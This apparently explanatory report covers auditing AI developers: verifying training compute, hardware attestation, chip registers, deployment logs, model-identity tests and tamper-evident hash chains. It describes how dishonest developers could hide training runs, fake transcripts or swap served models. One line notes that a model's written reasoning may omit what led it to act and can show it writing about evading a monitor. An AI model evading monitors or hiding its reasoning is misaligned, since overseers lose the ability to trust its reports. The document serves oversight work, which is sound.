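Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The act also singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The 20,000-chip run would be well above the EU threshold but below California's.

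The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies how to estimate training compute. In the annex, the Commission accepts both calculations described above. Providers may use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They should document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which an auditor can then check.

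A margin of 30% is large near the threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. An error in the utilisation estimate can account for the whole margin. In one worked example, the Commission estimates the compute for an image generator from 200,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. If the real utilisation had been 35%, the total would have been 30% lower.

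The providers also need to know which computation to include. The Commission's list may change as the technology does, but for now it looks like this:

| Computation | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (training material made by AI) that the public can't access | Yes, including samples the developer discarded |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
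| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Testing the model and red-teaming it | No |
| Research that helped only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then taught this one | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules affect which records an auditor needs. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. The final training set contains only those ten, so the auditor also needs logs from the machines that generated the data. Chips often redo a step during training because storing its result would take too much memory. Their built-in counters include these repeated operations, so an honest developer's counters may show more FLOP than the legal total.

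Auditors can also miscount tokens when a model trains on the same data more than once. In one of the Commission's examples, the training set had 61 billion tokens and the model went through it 164 times, so the correct count is about 10 trillion. An auditor who looked only at the size of the training files would have underestimated the compute by a factor of 164.

### Ruling out an undeclared run

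To rule out an undeclared training run, the auditor has to account for the use of every data centre the developer is known to have, and establish that the developer has no hidden ones.

*Compute accounting* covers the known data centres. The auditor works out how much computing the chips could have done, subtracts the amount that the declared work explains, and checks whether the remainder is large enough to hide a run above the threshold. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour, which cloud companies also use for billing.

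The 20,000 chips in the example were available for 43.2 million chip-hours. If the developer's records account for only four-fifths of those hours, the remaining 8.64 million could supply about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough to train a second model above the EU threshold. An auditor could confirm every detail of the declared run and still miss the second model.

An honest developer may also leave a gap of the same size. Baker and colleagues suggest that a sceptical auditor assume the declared work ran as efficiently as was practically possible, because otherwise a developer could finish early and secretly use the remaining time for other work. Suppose the auditor takes 50% as the best achievable utilisation, but the developer ran the whole fleet at 40% for all 90 days. The auditor would conclude that the declared model needed only 80% of the chip-hours, leaving a fifth unexplained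 even though the developer had hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues propose better estimates of achievable utilisation and technical help for developers who fall short of it.

Accounting also gets harder as companies buy more chips. A developer that runs 200,000 of the same chips for a year at 40% utilisation can do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be only 0.4% of this total, so to rule one out, the auditor would have to explain more than 99.6% of the chip time. Idle time and failed jobs could easily take up more than the remaining 0.4%. For California's threshold, the auditor could leave nearly 4% unexplained, which seems more achievable.

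Electricity meters could provide a record that the developer's own software doesn't produce. They are fairly good at showing whether chips were on, but much worse at showing how many operations the chips performed. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that the energy a chip needs per operation depends on the type of work, the cooling and the outside temperature. Meta saw the speed of one of its training runs vary by 1–2% with the time of day.

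A developer could also fill the gap by declaring work it never did. It might claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit code that includes calculations its chips skipped. Compute accounting therefore needs evidence beyond the developer's own job list that the declared work happened as described.

### Snapshots on the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips themselves record traces of the models they train. The system is meant for governments checking companies or one another. It would work as follows:

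1. At random moments, *firmware* (low-level software that controls the chip) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a piece of it. If the developer knew the times in advance, it could swap in other weights just before each copy.
2. The firmware computes a *hash* of the copy, a short fingerprint that would be different if the weights were different. It stores the hash where the developer can't change it, or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
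3. The developer keeps a *training transcript* of every run. It contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and *checkpoints*, which are complete copies of the weights saved along the way. At first the inspectors receive only hashes of this material, so they don't learn any trade secrets.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns which ones. They check the serial number of each chosen chip, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
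5. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test it on a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips that both of them trust and that has no connection to the outside world.
6. If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors can calculate the run's compute from it and check whether it broke any rules.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of the whole fleet. If a developer with 100,000 chips carried out an illegal run that needed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one month, the run would occupy about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the fleet, even at top speed. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. Each inspected chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and inspecting 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit puts the number at 771 inspections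 a year.

However, the 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP are only the part of the run above the legal limit. A snapshot from before that point cannot prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped before passing the limit. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. The hidden run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example would exceed the EU threshold by only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would need to examine roughly 3,000 chips a year to catch that excess in a fleet of 100,000.

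The inspectors have to trust the chipmaker, though not the developer, because the chipmaker writes and approves the firmware. A chipmaker working with the developer could leave a hidden way to switch off the snapshots. The inspectors also need the register to be complete.

People also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish it from AI work. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt for now, and inspectors could confirm only that the monitored chips had broken no rules. Shavit presents the system as a high-level design with unsolved problems, the hardest of which is telling a genuine training transcript from a fake one.

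### Re-running part of the training

*Proof-of-learning*, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, checks a training transcript by repeating only short segments of the training and comparing the resulting weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small random differences between chips would make the results drift apart.

The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The auditor first confirms that the initial weights look random, as they should before any training, and then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the auditor trains the model from the earlier checkpoint to the later one on the recorded data. The new weights won't match the recorded ones exactly, but the difference should be no larger than the chips' random variation would explain. If the run has 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten of them takes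 about 1% of the original training compute.

Jia and colleagues designed the method to settle who owns a model. They assumed a cheater who has a copy of the finished model and pretends to have trained it. An auditor of training compute faces a more capable opponent, a developer who knows exactly how the real training went and can spend heavily on a convincing false version. Shavit reports that even in the easier setting of ownership disputes, later researchers found ways to fake proofs that passed the original test.

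A developer could join records from different training runs and present them as one run. Every segment would be real except at the join. If there is one false join among 1,000 segments, an auditor who repeats ten segments at random has a 1% chance of finding it. It would work better to run tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that an auditor can regenerate.

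Choi and colleagues tested further defences in 2023. They had the developer train on the data in a verifiably random order, which prevents attacks that need a specially arranged sequence. They also checked whether each checkpoint had memorised the data the model had just seen, as a genuine checkpoint should. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but say the experiments have been limited so far. A dishonest developer could also attack through the code, for example with a "training" program that overwrites the weights with values prepared in advance.

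Reinforcement learning is a particular problem for these methods because the developer can't commit to the order of the training data beforehand. The model produces the data during training by attempting tasks, and it learns from the scores its attempts receive. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data instead, but the auditor would then have to examine more records and code.

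Even a reliable test would have to run on a computing cluster that both sides trust. The developer has to reveal its data and weights to the cluster, and the auditor has to be sure that the developer hasn't tampered with the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a mutually trusted facility like this as "a tall order". It might be easier to arrange between a company and its auditor than between two rival states.

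### Telling training from other work

Auditors could avoid much of this effort if they could tell from the outside what a chip was doing. *Workload classification* is the attempt to infer this from measurements such as power use, memory use and the traffic between chips. Training typically has a distinctive pattern because thousands of chips have to exchange updates to the same model, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in much smaller groups.

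The distinction matters because a developer with its own data centre can label its chip time however it likes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a company that claims to use 80% of its compute to serve customers and 20% for training, when the entire facility is running one large training run. Simple accounts would not reveal this. A cloud provider could notice that the machines were all connected to one another, but the company could get around this by presenting stages of the run as separate projects.

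Classifiers sometimes flag permitted runs and miss forbidden ones. A false alarm might force an honest developer to either reveal confidential work or remain under suspicion. A dishonest developer who has a copy of the classifier can keep modifying a forbidden run until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder. Auditors could also store the measurements and re-examine them when they have a better classifier, so a developer would have to worry about future methods as well as current ones.

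It is unclear how well this would work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that researchers still needed to build a set of labelled examples, develop classifiers and have people try to fool them. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power use and similar measurements to be difficult if the opponent is a state, but easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code. The auditor also has to trust the sensors, and if the developer controls them, their measurements are no more independent than the company's other logs.

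Restricting the connections between chips may be more practical than interpreting the chips' behaviour. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. Text answers to customers would be small enough to get through, but the much larger updates needed to train with other groups would not. An inspector would then only have to confirm that the outside connections are slow and that nobody has added a cable.

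### Counting operations in hardware

A more ambitious proposal uses a second processor to keep a running count of the operations behind every result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this second processor a *guarantee processor*. It would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and have access to all the data that goes in or out. It could sign statements about the chip's work, a form of hardware attestation, and would erase its signing key if anyone tried to open the enclosure.

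The count of operations has to follow the data between chips. *Technical Options* describes a scheme in which every chip starts with an empty memory, a new identity number and a count of zero. When a chip sends data to another, it attaches a list of all the chips that contributed to the data and how many operations each had done. The receiving chip merges this list with its own, keeping the higher number wherever a chip appears in both. At the end of training, adding up the entries gives the compute used to produce the finished model.

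Each chip's operations need a separate entry, because a single running total would count some of them twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back labelled 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 between them. With separate entries, the label shows which 2,000 came from A, so A doesn't add them again. Even for a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

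A developer could still try to hide earlier training by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips to reset the compute count to zero, and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. To guard against this, an auditor could inspect samples of incoming data and approve their hashes. The system could also impose a waiting period. If it stopped each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and kept the results out of new runs for three months, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

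The count would also differ from the legal figure. *Technical Options* acknowledges that the count may leave out computation whose results are not sent from one chip to another, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data. The European Commission wants providers to include discarded samples of this kind. An auditor with a genuine hardware count could therefore still need the data-generation logs to calculate the legal figure.

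To rule out undeclared runs, the guarantee processors would produce signed "receipts" for everything their chips did, including idle time. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity and none belongs to a run above the threshold, no capacity is left for a hidden run of that size. Unlike ordinary compute accounting, this method would not depend on guesses about utilisation. But the auditor would have to trust the enclosure, the processor's software and whoever can approve updates to that software.

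These systems were still mostly designs in 2025. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the verification of computing work as an unsolved problem and warned that some solutions could give governments far-reaching control over chips. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Petrie and colleagues pointed to a working prototype of a related idea, in which secure hardware runs a private test on a private model and reveals only the score. The prototype did not count training operations. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security.

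### Registers and inspections

All these methods cover only the chips an auditor knows about. To cover the rest, Shavit proposes a register that tracks every AI chip from the factory to its final owner. He considers this feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. In 2023 there were fewer than two dozen worldwide.

People would have to keep the register accurate, because owners resell, lose and scrap chips, and someone has to confirm that a chip reported as destroyed isn't running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors into data centres to count chips and install cameras. They point out that this could start immediately, whereas remote location checks need new or modified hardware. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

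Inspectors also protect the machines that produce the evidence. An electricity meter misses power from a backup generator it isn't connected to, so somebody has to look for generators and hidden cables. Signed statements from chips also depend on inspection. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's security features, but that the attack will usually leave damage an inspector can see. Petrie and colleagues think early guarantee processors would need occasional physical inspections and a register of owners and locations, although the processors were originally meant to make both unnecessary.

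Shavit estimated that catching any training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the estimate assumes that inspectors can reach every chip, and many older chips lack the necessary security features or have owners nobody has traced.

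An audit of a single company can begin with simpler evidence. The auditor could ask chip suppliers and cloud providers for sales and rental records, compare them with the company's list of clusters, and visit the data centres to count the chips. These checks could reveal a cluster the company had left off its list, which its own job logs might never show. They wouldn't uncover a data centre that a government was determined to hide.

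### What the number misses

The usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per training token can be far too low for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters generates 10¹³ tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so the attempts take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the selected tokens takes another 2.4 × 10²⁴. An auditor who counted only the tokens used for training would miss more than three-quarters of this compute. Together the two stages exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even before counting the model's original training.

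In *distillation*, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can acquire some of its abilities with little compute. The rules require the developer to count the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore stay below 10²⁵ FLOP even if much of its ability came from a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

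Developers can also combine models after training them. Petrie and colleagues describe a system of separately trained networks, each below the compute limit, in which software sends every question to the most suitable network. They expect this to work less well than a single large model, but the total training compute could not be determined from any individual run.

The training compute figure doesn't include compute used after training. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or running many copies on the same problem, can improve the results without changing the model's weights. Two products built on the same model would therefore have the same training compute, even if one could solve problems that the other could not.

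Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked the two by compute alone would probably have paid more attention to GPT-4.5. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

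## Logs of deployed systems

Deployment logs come from the machines that serve a model to its users. They can show an auditor what the model did on a given day, which a training compute figure cannot. A full set might contain the following fields.

| Field | Type of claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Number and time of requests | Quantity: how much people used the system |
| Model version | Identity: which weights were running |
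| System prompt (the hidden instructions that precede every conversation) | Identity: how the company had configured the product |
| Safety filters in force | Identity, and part of the evidence for a judgement about safeguards |
| Inputs and outputs | Event: whether the model gave a certain kind of answer |
| Tool calls | Event: what the model did outside the conversation, such as deleting a file |
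| Written reasoning | Event, and weak evidence about disposition |
| Human overrides | Event: who lifted a block or stopped a task |
| Configuration changes | Event, and identity over time |

Auditors usually need several fields together. Suppose a company claims that since March its chatbot has refused every request for help with nerve agents. The configuration changes show which filter was running on each day, and the inputs and outputs show whether any answers got through. The overrides show whether a member of staff switched the filter off for a particular customer.

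A model's written reasoning requires more caution than the other log fields because it may omit whatever led the model to act. It can still show that the model wrote about evading a monitor.

### One ledger from training to operation

In many companies these records sit in different places, and an investigator has to piece together a timeline from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single ledger instead. One of their examples is an invented bank that adapts an outside developer's model to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable one. The bank's ledger would have filled up as follows:

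1. **Training.** Small programs called *emitters* run inside the software that engineers already use. When fine-tuning starts or ends, an emitter writes an entry with the version of the data, the settings, the test results and a checksum of the finished model.
2. **Approval.** A manager enters the decision to release the model, with the reasons, the permitted users and any conditions. Staff enter exceptions to the normal rules in the same way.
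3. **Release.** Emitters in the release software record when the model went live, for which customers, and with which prompts and settings.
4. **Operation.** Further emitters record requests, filter activity and incidents. To protect privacy, an entry can hold a hash or a redacted summary of a conversation and point to a fuller log with stricter access rules.

Each log entry contains the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator can find the model version that answered a customer and trace it to its tests and to the manager who approved it. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later edits detectable.

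The bank can't see how the developer trained the original model. Under the proposal, the developer could publish a signed reference to its own ledger, giving the model's version and hash, and keep the rest confidential.

A program can check some rules on such a ledger without human help, such as whether an approval precedes every release. But the ledger records the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, so the bank would still have to interview staff to learn why the chatbot gave bad advice. It also covers only software that has an emitter. If an engineer manually starts a copy of the model on another server, no entry appears, and the chain of hashes will still look intact.

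So far, the only evidence for the design is a small open-source prototype that covers part of it. Nobody has studied how well auditors and developers would use such a ledger.

### Matching hashes

An auditor who tests a model in May can hash its weights and, in December, compare the result with the hash in the deployment log. If the two match, the weights are almost certainly identical. The developer's public documents can't establish this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card, which describes a model's training and intended use, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

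A weight hash covers only the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The weight hash could have stayed the same throughout. To cover the whole product, an auditor also needs hashes of the system prompt, the filters, the list of tools and the settings.

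A hash can't show whether a change matters. Companies often *quantise* a model, storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory. The quantised copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. More seriously, the developer's own software writes the hash into the log, so a dishonest developer could make it write May's hash no matter which model is running.

Hardware attestation would reduce this risk, because the chip would sign a statement about what it had loaded. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the slowdown for a small model on one H100. The protected system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, and about 15% fewer with a single request. The slowdown seems manageable for a busy service, but the company has to install suitable hardware and agree to the checks.

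### Comparing outputs

Auditors can also check a model's identity from its answers, without trusting the developer's log. Outsiders often have no alternative. They typically see only a fixed user interface and have no control over internal logging, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes.

Comparing answers word for word can't confirm which model a service is running. Cai and colleagues ran two open models on their own machines and sent the same 100 questions to commercial services offering those models. Even with deliberate randomness switched off, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because the chips and software differed. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, since a hidden instruction usually made other companies' models answer that they were Meta's Llama.

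Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked at the statistical pattern of many answers instead. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one.
2. They collected an average of ten continuations per passage from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the version under test. Each continuation had at most 50 tokens.
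3. They compared pairs of continuations of the same passage and counted the positions where both had the same token.
4. They combined the average counts into a distance:

Distance = matches within the trusted set + matches within the tested set − 2 × matches between the sets

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal. With 12 matches in each case, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If continuations from different sets match at only nine positions, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Chance can produce a small distance even when the model is the same, so Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with both sets from the trusted copy. They then chose a threshold that an honest service would exceed only 5% of the time.

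The *power* of a test is its chance of flagging a model that really is different. The median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-made). Power was 100% for swaps to an entirely different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 *endpoints*, each one Llama model at one provider. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this in the paper and say that no provider saw the results before publication. A flag showed only that an endpoint's answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. The provider might have used a cheaper model, quantised the right one or got the settings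 wrong.

The test works less well against a provider that cheats only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantised version, they detected the substitution no more often than expected by chance. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantised version, much worse than Gao and colleagues' results suggest. A provider could also recognise an auditor's standard prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

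*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the occasional substitution of another model for the claimed one. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable each answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, while an answer from another model is an outlier within it. The method corrects for the shift and counts the remaining outliers.

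TokenRhythm tried this with 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a substitute model. The power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and the false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints never exceeded 6.9%. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power in the settings where TokenRhythm compared the two tests. Under ordinary user settings, however, *API-TAIL* had 69% power against an older release of the claimed model from another provider, but none against the same release on the developer's own platform.

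These methods mostly address companies that host or resell other people's models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. They warn that an endpoint that passes such a check once may still change later.

A developer that serves its own secret model is harder to audit. An auditor can't use TokenRhythm's method without the weights, but could save a sample of answers during the audit and compare later answers with that sample. The auditor should send the later requests from ordinary accounts. Otherwise the developer could serve the audited model to the auditor and a different one to everybody else.

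The auditor also has to choose a test that fits the claim. TokenRhythm's method tolerates changes to the system prompt, which suits a customer who only wants to check that they are getting the model they paid for. An auditor who has certified the whole product would want the test to flag such a change.

### Continuous monitoring

A provider can change a model after an identity check, so auditors need tests cheap enough to repeat constantly. The cheapest test uses *log probabilities*, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the scores for the first token of the reply. At one provider, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints.

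A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the scores.

A newer method needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for inputs after which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. They then set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens, close to zero. If only two tokens are in contention, the chance that the model picks the leading one is:

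1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ temperature))

When the two tokens' scores are tied, the model has a 50% chance of picking either one. Suppose a tiny change to the model opens a gap of 0.05 between the scores. At a temperature of 1, the chance of picking the higher-scoring token rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, so a model that used to alternate between two replies now almost always gives the same one.

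The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and easily found suitable inputs on most of them. They say it costs a thirtieth as much as the best earlier text-only methods. As an example of what monitoring might reveal, they cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025. These faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model.

Frequent tests produce many false alarms. An hourly test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a single endpoint, so the auditor would need a much stricter threshold. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause, which might be a new model, a new prompt or a new type of chip. The configuration log can help the auditor find it. For example, if the answers changed on 3 June and the log shows a software update that day, the update is a likely explanation. If the log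 shows no change that could explain the alarm, the auditor should ask what is missing from it.

### Live certification

In *live certification*, an audit's conclusion remains valid only while certain conditions hold. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the system. It should also define which changes are *material*, meaning important enough to require a new review. After a material change, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until that review is complete. The rules might look like this invented example:

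| Change in the log | Response |
|---|---|
| The weight hash no longer matches the certified one | Suspend the certificate and retest the model |
| Someone relaxes a safety filter | Suspend the certificate and test the filter |
| The model gains a tool that can edit files on the company's servers | Review the new permissions before the tool goes live |
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt | Record the change and keep the certificate |

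A program can automatically detect a changed hash, but it takes more judgement to decide that a prompt edit only corrects the spelling. Changing a single word, such as "never", could matter a great deal. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have materiality thresholds, whereas nobody has agreed how much an AI system must change before it needs a new certificate.

A company that updates its product every week will rarely hold a valid certificate if the rules are too strict, but rules that are too loose can let many small changes add up to a large one. The program should therefore compare the live system with the audited version, because comparing it with the previous day's version would miss gradual change. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, which would let a review begin before the certificate lapses.

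### Why most alarms are false

Companies also search their logs for harmful use. Suppose that a product handles a million sessions and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand, but harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones that fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

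Someone has to judge the 1,009 flagged sessions. At ten minutes each, this would take one person 168 hours, or about four working weeks. A higher threshold would reduce the work but would probably miss more harmful sessions. For half of the flagged sessions to be harmful at the same catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine sessions in a million.

A second detector could screen the alarms first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about eight true alarms and one false one would remain. But two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, a security researcher's questions about malware may look just like a criminal's, so a reviewer may need to find out who the user is before deciding.

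The auditor also has to check that the detector catches 90% of harmful sessions. The flagged sessions aren't enough to check this, because they don't include the harmful sessions the detector missed. The auditor could plant known harmful sessions among the real ones and count how many the detector finds. This will overstate the detector's catch rate if the planted sessions are easier to recognise than real misuse.

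### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as *high-risk* to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. The article does not list particular fields for most of these systems, so a log might comply without containing full conversations or the model's reasoning.

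Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the period.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

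The Act's logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply to high-risk systems. These can include a simple program that ranks job applicants, but generally not a frontier model that writes code for its developer's own staff. If a recruitment tool runs on a frontier model, the duties apply to the tool. They do not cover general-purpose models as such, including those with systemic risk, which have separate rules under the Act. An auditor therefore can't assume that the law requires a frontier developer to keep the logs an audit needs.

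### The limits of deployment logs

A deployment log covers only the situations that arose. If an auditor has a complete log of a million sessions and establishes that none was harmful, the auditor can be 95% confident that the underlying rate of harmful sessions is below about three in a million, but only for sessions like those in the log. If no skilled chemist tried to misuse the chatbot during the logged period, the log contains no evidence of what would happen if one did. Similarly, a log may show that a filter blocked 400 requests before they reached the model, but not how the model would have answered them.

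Privacy concerns further limit what logs record. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to favour metadata over full text and to redact or aggregate sensitive material. A hash can later confirm that a transcript is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the conversation from it. If the company has deleted the transcript, the auditor may know when the conversation took place but not what the model wrote.

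Keeping all logs for longer would help auditors, but a theft would then expose more private information, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that companies could misuse the logs for surveillance. Even under the six-month minimum for high-risk systems, a company could delete its May logs before an auditor arrived in December.

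## Proving that a log is genuine

An auditor who receives the May logs in December still has to find out whether they are genuine, which depends on three properties. *Integrity* means nobody has altered a record since it was made. *Completeness* means nothing relevant is missing. *Truth at entry* means the event happened as the record describes.

Suppose a log of release checks contains the line "Model 7, 3 May, passed". The log lacks integrity if an engineer later changed "failed" to "passed". It is incomplete if model 7 failed twice before it passed and the software never recorded the failures. The line was false at entry if the software wrote "passed" without running the check.

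Cryptography can show very reliably whether somebody has altered a record, and it helps auditors notice some kinds of missing records. But it can't show whether a record was accurate when the software wrote it, because it works equally well on false records.

### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint called a hash. Two files could in principle share a hash, which cryptographers call a *collision*. Nobody has found one for SHA-256, and a search by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

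A log keeps growing, so a single hash of the file would soon be out of date. A *hash chain* solves this by including the previous hash in each new one. If "+" means joining two pieces of data end to end, the chain looks like this:

Link 1 = hash(starting value + record 1)

Link 2 = hash(link 1 + record 2)

Link 3 = hash(link 2 + record 3)

If an engineer changes record 1, link 1 changes, and so do links 2 and 3. An auditor who kept only the original link 3 can recompute the chain from the records and see that the result no longer matches.

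Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that anyone who could replace a log with a different one of the same length, without changing its final link, could also find a collision in the hash function. Suppose that two such logs end in the same link. If the inputs to the hash function at the last step were different, they form a collision. If they were identical, the last records and the previous links match, and the same reasoning applies one step earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, working backward must eventually reveal a collision.

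The proof works only if the auditor has the original last link. A company that holds the only copy of the chain can change record 1 and recompute every later link, producing a new chain that is just as consistent as the old one. For a million short records, this takes an ordinary computer a few seconds.

### Merkle trees

A chain is also inconvenient for checking a single record. The auditor would need all the records that came after it, which may be hundreds of thousands of other people's conversations. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. For a log with four records, A, B, C and D, the software would:

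1. hash each record, giving a, b, c and d;
2. hash these in pairs, giving ab = hash(a + b) and cd = hash(c + d);
3. hash the two results together, giving the *root* = hash(ab + cd).

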